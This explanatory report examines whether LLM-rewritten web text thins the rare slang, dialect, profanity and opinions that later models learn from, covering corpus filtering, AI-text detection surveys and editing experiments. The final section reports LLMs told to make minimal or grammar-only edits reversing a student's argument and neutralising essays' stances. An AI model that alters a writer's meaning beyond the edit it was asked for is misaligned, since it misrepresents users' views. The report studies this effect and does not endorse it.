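# Whether LLM-rewritten web text erodes the rare language that future models learn from

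## What linguistic tails are and how rewritten text reaches a training set

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers train LLMs on enormous quantities of writing, most of it from the public web. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people have used LLMs to draft and polish what they publish on the web, and some developers now use one model to rewrite web pages and then train another on the result. Later models therefore learn partly from text that earlier models wrote or rewrote.

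Slang, swearing, dialect and unpopular opinions are uncommon in web text as a whole, and they are obvious things for a person or program to remove when tidying up a post. The concern is that later models trained on text with less of this language may become worse at tasks that depend on knowing it, such as telling an abusive comment from a rude but friendly one.

### Prediction, pretraining and post-training

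An LLM processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. During training, software compares these probabilities with the token that did come next, then adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers, often billions of them) to make that token slightly more probable. After many adjustments, the probabilities roughly match the frequencies in the training text. A phrase that appears on a million pages becomes likely in the right context, while one that appears on forty pages usually stays unlikely.

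Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, argue that this objective by itself favours common wording and smooths over outliers, and that it remains the main driver of a model's behaviour after all later training. The first claim is slightly too strong, because a perfect predictor, sampled without adjustment, would produce a rare word as often as people do. The tilt towards common wording comes from imperfect learning, sampling settings that restrict a model to its likelier options, and the later training.

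Few companies document their training in detail, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes its data and methods, so its Olmo models show the relative sizes of the training stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining, the first and longest stage, on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens follows, weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and then a shorter stage on long documents. In post-training, the last stage, the model learns to follow instructions and match human preferences from example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and rewards. Pretraining supplies nearly all the running text, so a rare form is most likely to enter the training data at that stage.

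### From web crawl to corpus

The pretraining corpus is the large body of text from which a model first learns to predict the next token. Most developers start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots. Ettinger and colleagues extracted the plain text from 104 snapshots, running to the end of 2024, which gave 252.6 billion documents. They then filtered out spam and adult sites by web address, along with pages that were too short or too long, full of symbols or repetition, or not in English. This left 38.8 billion documents.

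The team then removed exact copies, which made up two thirds of the remaining documents, and near-copies, which made up almost a quarter of the rest. A last pass for repeated passages left 9.7 billion documents, under 4% of the starting number. Among near-identical pages, the team kept the most recently crawled, so if a site owner lightly polishes an old page with an LLM, the polished version may be the one that stays in the dataset.

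Other pipelines use similar steps in a different order. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes first removing exact duplicates, which cut the collection from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, and then applying a blacklist of spam and adult domains. *AICC* (2025) uses blacklists of both keywords and addresses, and a keyword blacklist can remove a page for a single word.

The Olmo team scored each remaining page with a quality classifier, a small program trained on examples of good and ordinary text. The good examples included two collections of chatbot conversations. The team then discarded low-scoring pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times. Such a classifier may well score LLM-polished prose higher than a forum thread, though this is a guess based on its training examples.

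### The tail of a distribution

Word frequencies are extremely uneven. Zipf's law, which *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026) calls a remarkably good approximation for many corpora, holds that a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank:

f(r) ≈ f(1) / r

Here f(1) is the frequency of the most common word and r is the rank of the word in question. The tenth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the most common, and the thousandth about a thousandth as often. *Zipfian Distributions in Child-Directed Speech* (Lavi-Rotbain and Arnon, 2023) cites a figure that 0.3% of distinct English words make up half of all the words in use. The remaining words form a long tail. Each is rare, but according to *Zipf's Law Arises Naturally When There Are Underlying, Unobserved Variables*, rare words are so numerous that a word drawn at random from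 a text is about as likely to be rare as common.

The start of the tail is a matter of convention. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) uses a loose threshold from psycholinguistics of ten occurrences per million words. If the most common word makes up 6% of a text, as "the" roughly does, Zipf's law puts that threshold at rank 6,000, and English has many times that number of words.

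Language models learn rare words less well than frequent ones. Algayres and colleagues tested small models, with around 150 million parameters, on pairs of sentences, one of which misused a word. A model passed if it gave "The cat is sleeping on the mat" a higher probability than "The boat is sleeping on the mat". Accuracy was about 21 percentage points lower for rare words than for frequent ones in models trained on 10 million words, and about 16 points lower in models trained on 100 million. These models are tiny by current standards, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

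Words are the easiest thing to count, but in *Losing our Tail, Again*, Vanmassenhove (2025) observes the same lopsided pattern in word endings, sentence structure and sound. The linguistic tail consists of the words, constructions, dialect features and opinions that are rare in a given body of text, so what belongs to it depends on which text is being measured.

### Rare in a corpus, ordinary in a community

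Swearing is the clearest example. Monash Lens' *201 ways to say ‘f\*ck’* reports on 1.7 billion words of web text from news sites, organisations and blogs, but not social media. Vulgar words made up 0.036% of the American portion, yet between 12% and 13.3% of the Americans in the data used at least one. *Taboo language across the globe* (Sulpizio, Günther and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that swearing makes up 0.5% of the words adults speak, about 80 words a day, and 1% of the words on Twitter. Both rates are more than ten times the American web figure, though the comparison is rough because the studies used different word lists. Profanity also has a tail of its own, as the Monash researchers found 201 variants of one word.

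Even on the web, the rate varies between sites. *The Power of Profanity* found a swear word in 8.9% of 100,000 reviews of local businesses on Yelp and in 3.5% of 200,000 reviews on Amazon. Abuse is not the main use of these words. Sulpizio and colleagues list humour, emphasis, pain relief and group bonding among their uses, and stress that only a particular community can decide what counts as taboo.

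The gap is wider for dialect. African American Language (AAL) is a variety of English that many Black Americans speak, and it has its own consistent grammar. "He be driving" means that he drives habitually, and "He at home" leaves out "is" by rule. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to search for AAL in 12 open corpora. It flagged 0.18% of documents in the corpus with the highest share and 0.007% in another. A corpus restricted to educational pages had even less. Even these figures may be too high, because native speakers who checked a sample from one corpus found AAL features in fewer than half of the texts the classifier had flagged.

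Opinions are harder to count. Stance is the position a text takes on its subject and how firmly it takes it. A view that one person in fifty holds will be rare in any corpus that samples the public fairly, though it may be common sense to the people who hold it. But opinionated writing in general is plentiful. Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Register Always Matters*, found about 416 billion tokens of it in one English web corpus. The tail of stance consists of particular positions, so the volume of opinionated writing in a corpus is a poor guide to how many of those positions it contains.

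The same count shows how unevenly a corpus covers register, the style of language suited to a situation, from casual talk to formal prose. Informational pages made up 695 billion tokens, discussion forums 314 billion, and interviews and speeches 32 billion. Myntti and colleagues also trained small models on different mixtures and found that adding forum or spoken text, at the expense of instructions, description and opinion, lowered scores on standard tests. Those tests mostly cover science, general knowledge and everyday reasoning. A developer who tunes a corpus to them has a reason to cut casual language, whether or not an LLM has rewritten any text.

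Some of this trimming predates LLM rewriting. The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), which is widely used and comes from a 2019 crawl, excludes every page that contains a word from a list of "bad" words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) found that this rule removed 42% of documents in African American English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Only 31% of the excluded documents were in clusters of largely sexual content. More recent filters use statistical models instead of word lists, but 13 of the 16 automated filters that Deas and colleagues tested were still more likely to discard African American English than mainstream English. A shortage of dialect in a corpus therefore doesn't prove that LLM rewriting caused it.

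### Two kinds of rewriting

LLM-rewritten text is text that a person wrote first and an LLM then edited, paraphrased or rephrased. It is one kind of synthetic text, a term that also covers anything a model writes from a prompt alone. An invented example shows what can change. Someone writes:

> landlord STILL ain't fixed the damn heater lol. he be saying next week every week. man is full of shit

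and asks an LLM to clean it up before posting:

> My landlord has still not repaired the heater, despite repeatedly promising to do so the following week. The situation has been very frustrating.

The rewrite keeps the facts, and "repeatedly" preserves the sense of the habitual "be". It removes the casual register, the profanity and the dialect grammar. It also loses part of the stance, because the accusation that the landlord is a liar becomes a report of a feeling.

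In this case the rewriting happens before publication. Sourati and colleagues describe people using LLMs for emails, assignments, application essays and social media posts. Nobody labels the edited text, and a crawler collects it like any other page. The first draft usually never reaches the web, so a developer could not recover it.

Developers do the other kind of rewriting themselves, after the crawl. For Olmo 3's midtraining, Ettinger and colleagues had an LLM rewrite web pages about mathematics, which yielded 5.6 billion tokens. They also had an LLM turn posts and comments from academic sections of the discussion site Reddit into multiple-choice questions, which made up 5.9% of the midtraining mix. Mathematics pages have little slang to lose, but a Reddit thread may have plenty, and a quiz question preserves almost none of it. With this kind of rewriting, however, the developer still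 has the source text, knows which documents are synthetic, and decides how much of each to use, so a finding about one kind may not apply to the other.

### The chain from edited page to moderation system

The worry about harmful language depends on four claims, each of which can hold or fail separately.

1. LLM editing removes rare forms from what people write.
2. Enough edited text enters pretraining corpora to change their composition.
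3. Later models learn the narrower distribution.
4. Those models recognise harmful language less well.

Researchers can test the first claim directly by comparing drafts with their edited versions. It could hold for some forms and fail for others, or depend on what the user asks for. They can also measure the second, but less precisely, because they must estimate how much of the web is LLM text and how much of that text gets through the filters. Machine output in web crawls is not new. Dodge and colleagues found machine-translated patents in C4.

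The third claim concerns recursive training, which means training each model partly or wholly on the output of earlier ones. Model collapse is the degradation that can follow. Some authors define it as a general loss of quality and others as a loss of variety. Tail loss is the part of it in which rare forms become rarer or vanish. Vanmassenhove uses "model collapse" chiefly in this distributional sense. The evidence comes from experiments, usually with models much smaller than commercial ones, and scale could matter. In 5.9 trillion tokens, a form that occurs once in ten million tokens occurs 590,000 times. Halving its share would still leave 295,000 examples, unless the filters had already removed them.

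The last claim is about toxicity, meaning rude, hateful or abusive language, which researchers usually score with an automatic classifier. Toxicity and profanity overlap only in part. As Dodge and colleagues note, people can be hateful without using any listed word, and the offensiveness of a word can depend on who says it to whom. Toxicity identification, the ability to tell toxic text from harmless text, also differs from a tendency to produce toxic text. A model might acquire this ability in post-training from a modest number of labelled examples. The evidence on this claim is mostly indirect, because it comes from models whose developers filtered toxic text out of the corpus or trained on synthetic text, and neither is quite the same as training on LLM-polished pages.

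## How much of the web is written or edited by language models

LLM editing can change what later models learn only if a lot of edited text reaches the web. By mid-2025, a detector classified about a third of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted. Estimates for all English pages online in summer 2026, old and new, range from a tenth to a third. These figures all depend on software that infers a text's origin from its style.

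### New pages and all pages

In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) found that the combined share of AI-generated and AI-assisted text in their web samples rose from zero before ChatGPT's launch to about 35% by mid-2025. They took 33 monthly samples, from August 2022 to May 2025, from the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that saves copies of web pages. They aimed for 10,000 addresses a month and allowed one page per host, so that large and small sites counted equally. They used the earliest saved copy of each page because its date roughly matches publication. After dropping pages that were not in English or had no paragraph of at least 100 words, they ran the longest paragraph of each page through Pangram v3, a commercial detector that estimates how much of a text is AI-generated, AI-assisted or human.

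In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 random English pages, regardless of publication date, from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. The share was over one third among pages published after ChatGPT's release.

That one-third figure covers only pages with a publication date in their code, which make up 10% to 15% of pages in a crawl, according to Pew Research Center's methodology. It therefore describes at most about 1,500 pages from July 2026, all dated after 30 November 2022. Blogs and news sites probably date their pages more often than shops do, so the undated majority may look different. The exact figure is 35%, the same as in Dolezal and colleagues' study, but the match is partly a coincidence because Pew's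 pages were published over more than three and a half years, while the other 35% refers to pages that were new in mid-2025.

The AI share of all web pages lags behind the AI share of new ones, and it can keep rising after the share of new pages levels off, because new pages keep arriving and old ones disappear. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites work by the firm Graphite in which the AI share of new English articles held roughly steady from early 2025 to early 2026. The paper estimates that the AI share of all pages grew by 4.6 percentage points a year before January 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after it.

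Their survey is the largest of these, covering 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. They estimate that 24% of pages with at least 500 characters of main text contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was higher on .com addresses (29.5%) than on .gov addresses (5.8%), and higher on the least-linked sites (27.5%) than on the most-linked (11.6%).

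Visokay and colleagues' estimate for English-only pages is 32.8%, more than three times Pew's figure from a month earlier, although both teams used the same free detector from Pangram. Some of the gap arises because Visokay and colleagues left out the shortest pages, and AI text is about twice as common on long pages as on short ones. They also analysed only the main text, whereas Pew used Common Crawl's text files, which usually include menus and footers. Unlike Pew, they corrected for detector error.

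### How detectors go wrong

A detector can miss AI text or flag human text. If p is the true share of AI pages, s the share of AI pages that the detector catches, and f the share of human pages that it wrongly flags, then

flagged share = p·s + (1 − p)·f

and therefore

p = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

Pew's detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, so its false positive rate, f, is about 0.01. Visokay and colleagues found that the same model caught 72% of fully AI-generated English text on one benchmark. Correcting Pew's 10% with those rates gives about 13%. For the true share to be 32.8%, the detector would have to miss over 70% of AI text. That is possible at Pew's stricter setting, but seems unlikely given that its results closely matched those of Pangram's better commercial model. The true figure for English pages is probably between the two estimates, which nobody has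 yet reconciled.

False alarms matter most when AI text is rare. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) gives the example of a web where 5% of sites are machine-written. A detector that catches all of these sites but wrongly flags 1% of the others would be wrong about one in six of the sites it flags.

The best commercial detectors now make few mistakes in identifying text that an LLM wrote from start to finish. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that Pangram 4.1 caught 96.7% of such documents and flagged no human-written ones. Visokay and colleagues ran the previous version, Pangram 4, on 20,100 pages from before 2022, and it flagged two.

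LLM-rewritten text is harder to detect reliably. *Frontier models need only one text* gives no Pangram score for AI prose that expresses human ideas, the case closest to rewriting. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two commercial detectors on essays from before ChatGPT. Both rarely labelled an essay "AI", but their false alarms rose sharply when "mixed" labels were counted too. The headline figures for the web all include mixed or assisted text. Visokay and colleagues tested detectors on writing by people who had worked with an LLM. Pangram's free model flagged 94% of the texts, while Binoculars, another free detector, flagged 34%. The Pangram models also flagged at least a quarter of the texts in which the LLM had written less than a quarter of the words. A flagged page may therefore contain anything from a few LLM-polished sentences to entirely generated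 text.

Detectors also perform poorly on short texts. When Dolezal and colleagues tested Binoculars on passages of ten words or fewer, it flagged 62% of the AI passages and 35% of the human ones. Pangram v3 made no errors above 50 words, though the team tested only 20 AI and 20 human texts at each length. The surveys leave out short pages because detectors are unreliable on them. Visokay and colleagues score a whole comment thread as one document and report nothing about individual posts, comments or reviews. Common Crawl also cannot reach much of social media.

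These gaps matter because slang and swearing are most common in casual posts. He and Govindan cite earlier studies in which machine-generated text grew sharply on Medium and Quora but slowly on Reddit. The web-wide percentages may overstate how much AI text has reached forums, but the surveys are not enough to establish this.

Pangram's free model caught only 36% of the AI text in a non-English test set, so Visokay and colleagues' estimate of 17.0% for non-English pages is unreliable. The free detectors also miss text from newer LLMs. He and Govindan's system, which relies on Binoculars, missed every test site they built with GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5.

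### Edited or generated

Most of these percentages combine LLM-rewritten pages with fully generated ones. Rewriting can delete slang that someone had typed, while a generated page only makes existing slang a smaller share of all web text.

He and Govindan tried to isolate generated text by classifying whole sites, using 15 pages from each. Their method mostly ignores polishing, and it wrongly classed as generated under 1% of test sites made of human text that an LLM had rewritten. Of the sites they dated to early 2026, 20.9% were mostly machine-written, compared with 2.0% in late 2022. The figure for early 2025 was 25.0%, and they suspect it fell afterwards because the detector misses more text from newer LLMs. Much of the AI text on the web is therefore probably generated, but the share that is LLM-rewritten in the strict sense remains unknown.

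Some generated text seems to be replacing human writing on sites that existed before ChatGPT. He and Govindan examined 34,172 sites with at least four pages from before ChatGPT's launch and four from after. On 14% of them, the later pages scored clearly closer to machine text. When they shuffled the dates at random, only 1% of sites met the same test.

### Signs of change in the language itself

Dolezal and colleagues also tested six common beliefs about AI text. They surveyed 853 people, nearly all in the United States, and about 300 responded to each belief. Then, for each month, they compared the AI share of their sample with a measurement of its pages. The correlation coefficient ρ runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship, and p is the probability of a correlation at least that strong arising by chance.

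| As AI text spreads, pages... | Respondents who agreed | ρ | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| become more alike in meaning | 60.9% | 0.47 | 0.004 |
| become more positive | 72.0% | 0.56 | 0.0003 |
| become more alike in style | 83.0% | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| contain more factual errors | 75.1% | −0.19 | 0.27 |
| link less to other sites | 69.9% | −0.12 | 0.48 |
| become longer and emptier | 60.7% | −0.02 | 0.89 |

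Only the results for meaning and positivity are statistically significant. The team measured similarity in meaning with software that represents each page as a list of numbers and compares the lists. On a scale where 1 means identical, pairs of AI pages averaged 0.0701, a third higher than the 0.0526 for pairs of other pages, but both scores are low. The gap in positive sentiment was much wider, with AI pages scoring 0.7042 and other pages 0.3400. If human pages kept their score, a 35% AI share would lift the average for the web from 0.34 to about 0.47.

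The monthly correlations are weak evidence that AI text caused either change. The AI share rose through the period, so it would correlate with anything else that rose. The p-values also assume that each month is an independent observation, but neighbouring months tend to be similar. A better analysis would compare month-to-month changes, or test whether past LLM use helps predict later language beyond what past language already predicts. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) takes the second approach and reports no significant effect for local news (p = 0.114).

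Comparing AI pages directly with other pages mostly avoids the time problem, but the two groups contain different kinds of page. He and Govindan found a clear financial motive on 79.6% of machine-written sites and 59.9% of others, and sales copy is cheerful whether a person or a model writes it. Detectors also sort pages by style, so the sorting itself creates some of the difference in style between the groups. Comparing drafts with their edited versions avoids both problems.

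The null result on style is no stronger. With 33 monthly points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.34 to be significant, and the measured 0.24 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from roughly −0.1 to 0.5. Dolezal and colleagues also used a crude measure, the number of three-character sequences two pages shared in their first 2,000 characters, which would barely register the loss of a few slang words. And when 35% of pages are AI text, only about 12% of random pairs consist of two AI pages, so even very uniform AI writing would move the average only slightly. The 83% who believe that individual styles are disappearing could still be right.

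Some wording has clearly become more common. Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes rose from 5.8 to 11.2 per 10,000 words between early 2023 and early 2026 on dated pages from after ChatGPT's release. The combined frequency of a list of words that LLMs favour, including "delve" and "pivotal", rose from 11.9 to 26.0. A decline in a rare word is much harder to detect than a rise in a favoured one, because the rare word has few occurrences to begin with.

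*Testing English News Articles for Lexical Homogenization* (Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich, 2025) looked directly for a loss of variety by comparing about 33,000 online news articles from 2018 with about 29,000 from 2024. Words typical of LLMs rose from 0.230% to 0.347% of the text. Two halves of the same year's articles differed by only 0.016 percentage points, so the rise is well outside chance variation.

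Vocabulary stayed about as varied or became more varied, depending on the measure. The average share of distinct words in each 50-word stretch barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.881, and a second measure was also flat. A third measure, the average number of words a text runs before repetition passes a set level, rose from 214 to 255, which means more variety.

But all three measures score one article at a time. If every journalist replaced regional words with the same polished synonyms, each article could score as high as before even though the whole collection had lost words. Fitterer and colleagues doubt their own measures for this reason and suggest tracking individual words instead. Professional news also contains little slang or dialect to begin with. The sample may not have included much LLM text either. An audit that Visokay and colleagues cite detected AI use in only about 9% of American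 newspaper articles in summer 2025.

### From pages to training tokens

Even a perfect count of AI pages would not give the AI share of a pretraining corpus, because developers drop some pages and repeat others, and long pages contribute more tokens than short ones. If AI pages are a share p of the crawl, L times as long as human pages on average, and k times as likely to survive filtering (counting repeats), their share of training tokens is

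p·L·k / (p·L·k + 1 − p)

If p is 24% and AI and human pages are equally long, AI text makes up 39% of tokens when its pages survive twice as often as human pages, and 14% when they survive half as often. None of the surveys measured this survival ratio, k. A quality classifier like Olmo 3's might raise k above 1, while removing near-identical pages could lower it.

Filtering out short pages probably raises the share of AI text among those that remain. Of 50 million crawled pages that He and Govindan checked, only 27% had at least 200 tokens of English and passed a quality filter designed for training data. Most of the rejected pages were too short. The remaining pages contain longer prose, where Visokay and colleagues found AI text to be most common.

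Pages in Common Crawl also don't always end up in a training corpus. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) traces gibberish pages that website owners generate to trap crawlers. Two Common Crawl snapshots contained 36 of these pages, but only one of the pages ended up in FineWeb, a large open corpus built from Common Crawl. Fluent LLM prose would presumably be kept far more often.

The share of AI text in a training pool also depends on when the pages were crawled. Visokay and colleagues' growth rates imply that about 11% of pages contained AI text in January 2025, just after the last of Olmo 3's snapshots. Most of those snapshots predate ChatGPT, so the AI share of the pool was probably well below 11% before filtering. A developer who trained only on crawls from 2026 would start with about twice the January 2025 share.

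## What LLM editing does to register and stance

Comparisons of drafts with their edited versions show that LLMs make casual writing more formal and less personal, and usually make different people's texts more alike. The evidence on stance is more limited, but it shows some opinions becoming neutral and others reversing.

### Why edits pull text towards a middle register

After pretraining alone, a model can continue a forum quarrel as readily as a legal notice. Post-training narrows that range. One common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains the model to produce more answers like those human raters preferred, which tend to be polite, tidy and balanced. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (Utami and Sasano, 2026) cites an argument by Tom Juzek and Zina Ward that LLMs overuse words such as "delve" because RLHF raters reward text that sounds polished. *How LLMs Distort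 Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) cites other work suggesting that RLHF reduces diversity.

Raters may also favour wording just because it is familiar, a tendency known as typicality bias. The standard formula for RLHF shows why even a slight bias could matter. If base(y) is the probability of an answer y before this training, the ideal result of the training is

tuned(y) ∝ base(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

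Here r(y) is the reward for the answer, and a smaller β lets training move the model further from where it started. Suppose the reward consists of the answer's quality, s(y), plus a familiarity bonus, α · log base(y). Then

tuned(y) ∝ base(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(s(y) / β)

The bias raises the original probabilities to a power greater than 1, which makes common wording more common and rare wording rarer. If two equally good phrasings have probabilities of 99% and 1%, a power of 2 reduces the second to about 0.01%.

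Decoding, the step that chooses words from the model's probabilities, can have the same effect. Many systems have a setting called temperature, T, which raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while T = 0.7 reduces the 1% option in the example to 0.14%.

Temperature is probably not the main cause, though. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had LLMs rewrite 50 stories at temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1, and the pattern of changes was nearly identical each time. Post-training is a more likely explanation, but none of these experiments compared edits by the same model before and after it. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* also cites likely wording and raters' preferences as causes, but doesn't test either.

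### A shifted average and a smaller spread

An edit can move the average of a collection without making its texts more alike. If an LLM added three commas to every post, the average would rise by three and the posts would differ as much as before. If it instead pulled every post towards ten commas, the differences would shrink. Suppose a text scores x on some feature, the LLM's usual value is m, and the edit moves the text a fraction λ of the way there:

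x′ = (1 − λ)x + λm

The average moves the same fraction towards m. The variance, a standard measure of spread, shrinks to (1 − λ)² times its former value, and the texts furthest from m change most.

A lower average and a smaller spread can each thin the linguistic tail. A lower average makes a form rarer everywhere, whereas a smaller spread mostly affects the few texts that use it heavily. Vanmassenhove lists comparisons between one AI text and one human text among the blind spots in research on diversity. Two texts cannot show how much a whole collection varies.

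### Casual writing becomes more formal

Van Nuenen's main experiment measured how LLM rewriting changed both the average and the spread of 13 features of style. It used 300 personal stories, averaging 244 words, from sources that included Reddit, transcribed oral histories and a collection of written recollections. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote each story under three prompts. One asked the model to improve the story, one only to rewrite it, and one to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone.

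Under the "improve" prompt, each of the 13 features moved in the same direction with all three models. On average, contractions such as "can't" fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%, while words became 8.5% longer and commas rose by 67%. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. In one oral history, Gemini replaced a speaker's "gonna" with standard prose. The plain "rewrite" prompt had effects just as large, so the changes did not depend on asking for improvement.

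Asking the model to preserve the author's voice reduced the average effect size (the change in a feature's average divided by its standard deviation) by about a third, from 1.11 to 0.76. Contractions hardly changed under this prompt, and they rose slightly with GPT and Claude. But the loss of first-person pronouns and of function words, such as "the" and "of", shrank by only 10% to 15%.

The effect also depended on the starting register. Contractions fell most in the oral histories (an effect of −1.15), less in Reddit posts (−0.53) and hardly at all in the recollections, which were already fairly formal (−0.11). The equation above predicts this pattern if the models' usual register is fairly formal. Van Nuenen describes the recollections as gaining contractions, which would mean the texts converged from both sides, but the negative figure indicates a small loss. The evidence that casual text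 becomes more formal is therefore stronger than the evidence that formal text becomes more casual.

The stories also became more alike. Across a wider set of 58 features, variance fell in 78% with Claude, 74% with Gemini and 60% with GPT. But the vocabulary within each story became more varied, by 53% on one measure. A collection can therefore become more uniform even when each text in it uses a more varied vocabulary, a possibility that led Fitterer and colleagues to doubt their own measures of news vocabulary.

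### How much variety is lost

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, since published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, mainly measures how much texts differ from one another. It covers more than 880,000 texts, but its best-known result comes from a controlled experiment on 2,000 of them, in which LLM rewriting cut the variance of writing complexity by 21–50%. Half of the 2,000 were stories from a Reddit writing forum and half were abstracts of computer science papers, all from before ChatGPT. GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrote them under neutral prompts, such as "Rephrase the following text". The team then scored each text's complexity by averaging five measures of vocabulary and sentence structure.

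The main results cover two prompts, three models and two kinds of text. Variance fell significantly in ten of the twelve combinations, by 18% to 50%, so the headline range of 21–50% slightly overstates the smallest effect. In one of the other two, the fall was too small to be significant. In the other, where Llama 3 corrected the grammar and syntax of abstracts, variance rose by 23%. If every text had moved the same fraction λ of the way towards a common score, a 21–50% cut would imply that λ was between about 0.11 and 0.29.

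Most of the other texts served to track writing over time. After ChatGPT's launch, monthly variance fell in Reddit stories, abstracts and local news, while average complexity rose. The timing is only loosely consistent with LLMs as the cause. Variance in abstracts had been falling since 2018, and in local news it dropped sharply at the launch, before many contributors could have changed how they worked. The statistical link with AI use on Reddit depends on a delay of up to 20 months, and the data end 24 months after the launch.

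The same paper tested whether rewriting hides who wrote a text by training classifiers on original texts to predict traits such as age, political party and personality, then applying them to rewritten versions. Scores fell by about six percentage points on average. The score for predicting age group dropped from 0.351 to 0.260, close to the 0.244 expected from guessing. Politicians' speeches looked as if they came from older and more Democratic speakers after rewriting.

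Part of this fall may come from a shift in the average. If rewriting makes every speaker sound older, a classifier trained on unedited speeches will call too many speakers old, even if the differences between speakers remain. Retraining the classifiers on rewritten text would show how much information rewriting removes. The paper's examples of lost cues also vary in strength. The correlation between extraversion and pronoun use fell only slightly, from 0.064 to 0.055, although it stopped being statistically significant. Several links between swearing and personality remained after rewriting.

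Complexity scores and personality cues are indirect evidence about the tail. Ju, Blix and Williams (2025), in *Domain Regeneration*, measured the tail directly, though in text that LLMs generated rather than edited. They gave LLMs the opening of a Wikipedia or news article, or the title of a thread from "Explain Like I'm 5", a question-and-answer forum, and had the models write the rest. They then compared the originals with the LLM versions on five measures, four of sentence structure and one of reading difficulty.

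For their main Llama models, the spread narrowed in 14 of 15 combinations of measure and source. In twelve cases the human text had a long tail of unusually complex sentences or articles, and the tail shrank in nine of them. Temperature was 1 throughout, so it can't explain the loss. The tail includes rare but grammatical constructions, such as a long sentence that opens with a whole clause as its subject.

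On several measures, however, the models' forum answers were simpler than the human ones and their Wikipedia text was more complex, so the averages did not settle on one middle register. Ju and colleagues conclude that the models can tell the sources apart but exaggerate the differences between them. A corpus full of such text could keep its broad contrast between forum and encyclopedia while losing variety within each. This result may not carry over to editing, because the models in van Nuenen's experiment, which worked from a user's draft, changed casual text most.

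Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues (2025) found a similar narrowing in the grammar of news text written by models from 2023. In *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory*, they analysed *New York Times* openings and versions that six LLMs wrote from the headline and first three words. Individual journalists differed more from one another than from an LLM, and the LLMs barely differed among themselves. Some of the variation among the 12 journalists may be noise, because the minimum sample for each was only a little over 100 sentences. Four of the models were original LLaMA models, which had no preference training, so RLHF cannot explain all of the similarity among the LLMs.

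Zamaraeva and colleagues also sorted words into fine grammatical classes. The human sample contained 66 classes that appeared in none of the LLM text, and 43 of these were among the rarest tenth. The pooled LLM text also contained 70 classes that were missing from the human sample. Any sample will miss some forms this rare by chance, so the 66 missing classes alone don't show that LLM text loses rare forms.

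### What happens to opinions

In Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment, 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The team randomly assigned 45 of them to work without an LLM and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. About half of those with access used it heavily, which usually meant that it generated at least 40% of the essay. Neutral essays were 68.9% more common among these heavy users than among people without access. This increase is relative, so it could be, for example, a rise from 30% to about 51% of essays.

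Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were just as satisfied with them. People who used the LLM only for information or advice wrote essays much like those of the group without access to it.

The rise in neutrality is weaker evidence than a fully randomised result would be, because participants were randomly given access to the LLM but chose how heavily to use it. People with no firm view on money and happiness may have been more willing to let the LLM write their essays, and would have been more likely to sound neutral anyway. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who did not would avoid this problem. The LLM also generated much of the text in the heavy users' essays, so the result is mainly about co-writing rather than editing.

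A second experiment tested editing itself on 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, each with an expert's comments and the student's own revision. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revised the same drafts under five kinds of instruction, including minimal edits and grammar corrections only. Software measurements showed that the students' revisions shifted the essays' meaning slightly and in many directions, while the LLMs' revisions shifted it further and in roughly the same direction. Even when told to make minimal edits, the LLMs cut pronouns by 31–56% and increased adjectives by 40–87%.

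Some grammar edits changed the argument. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and concluded that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku reversed the premise by writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and it dropped the "perhaps". The experts' comments may have encouraged some changes of substance, but the shifts were generally larger when the team left those comments out.

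In this set of essays, the edits leaned towards support for self-driving cars rather than neutrality. They also used more emotional language, both positive and negative. An LLM edit can evidently replace a writer's position as well as soften it. But the experiment covered only one topic, so it cannot show how often this happens elsewhere, and the evidence for reversed conclusions consists of examples.

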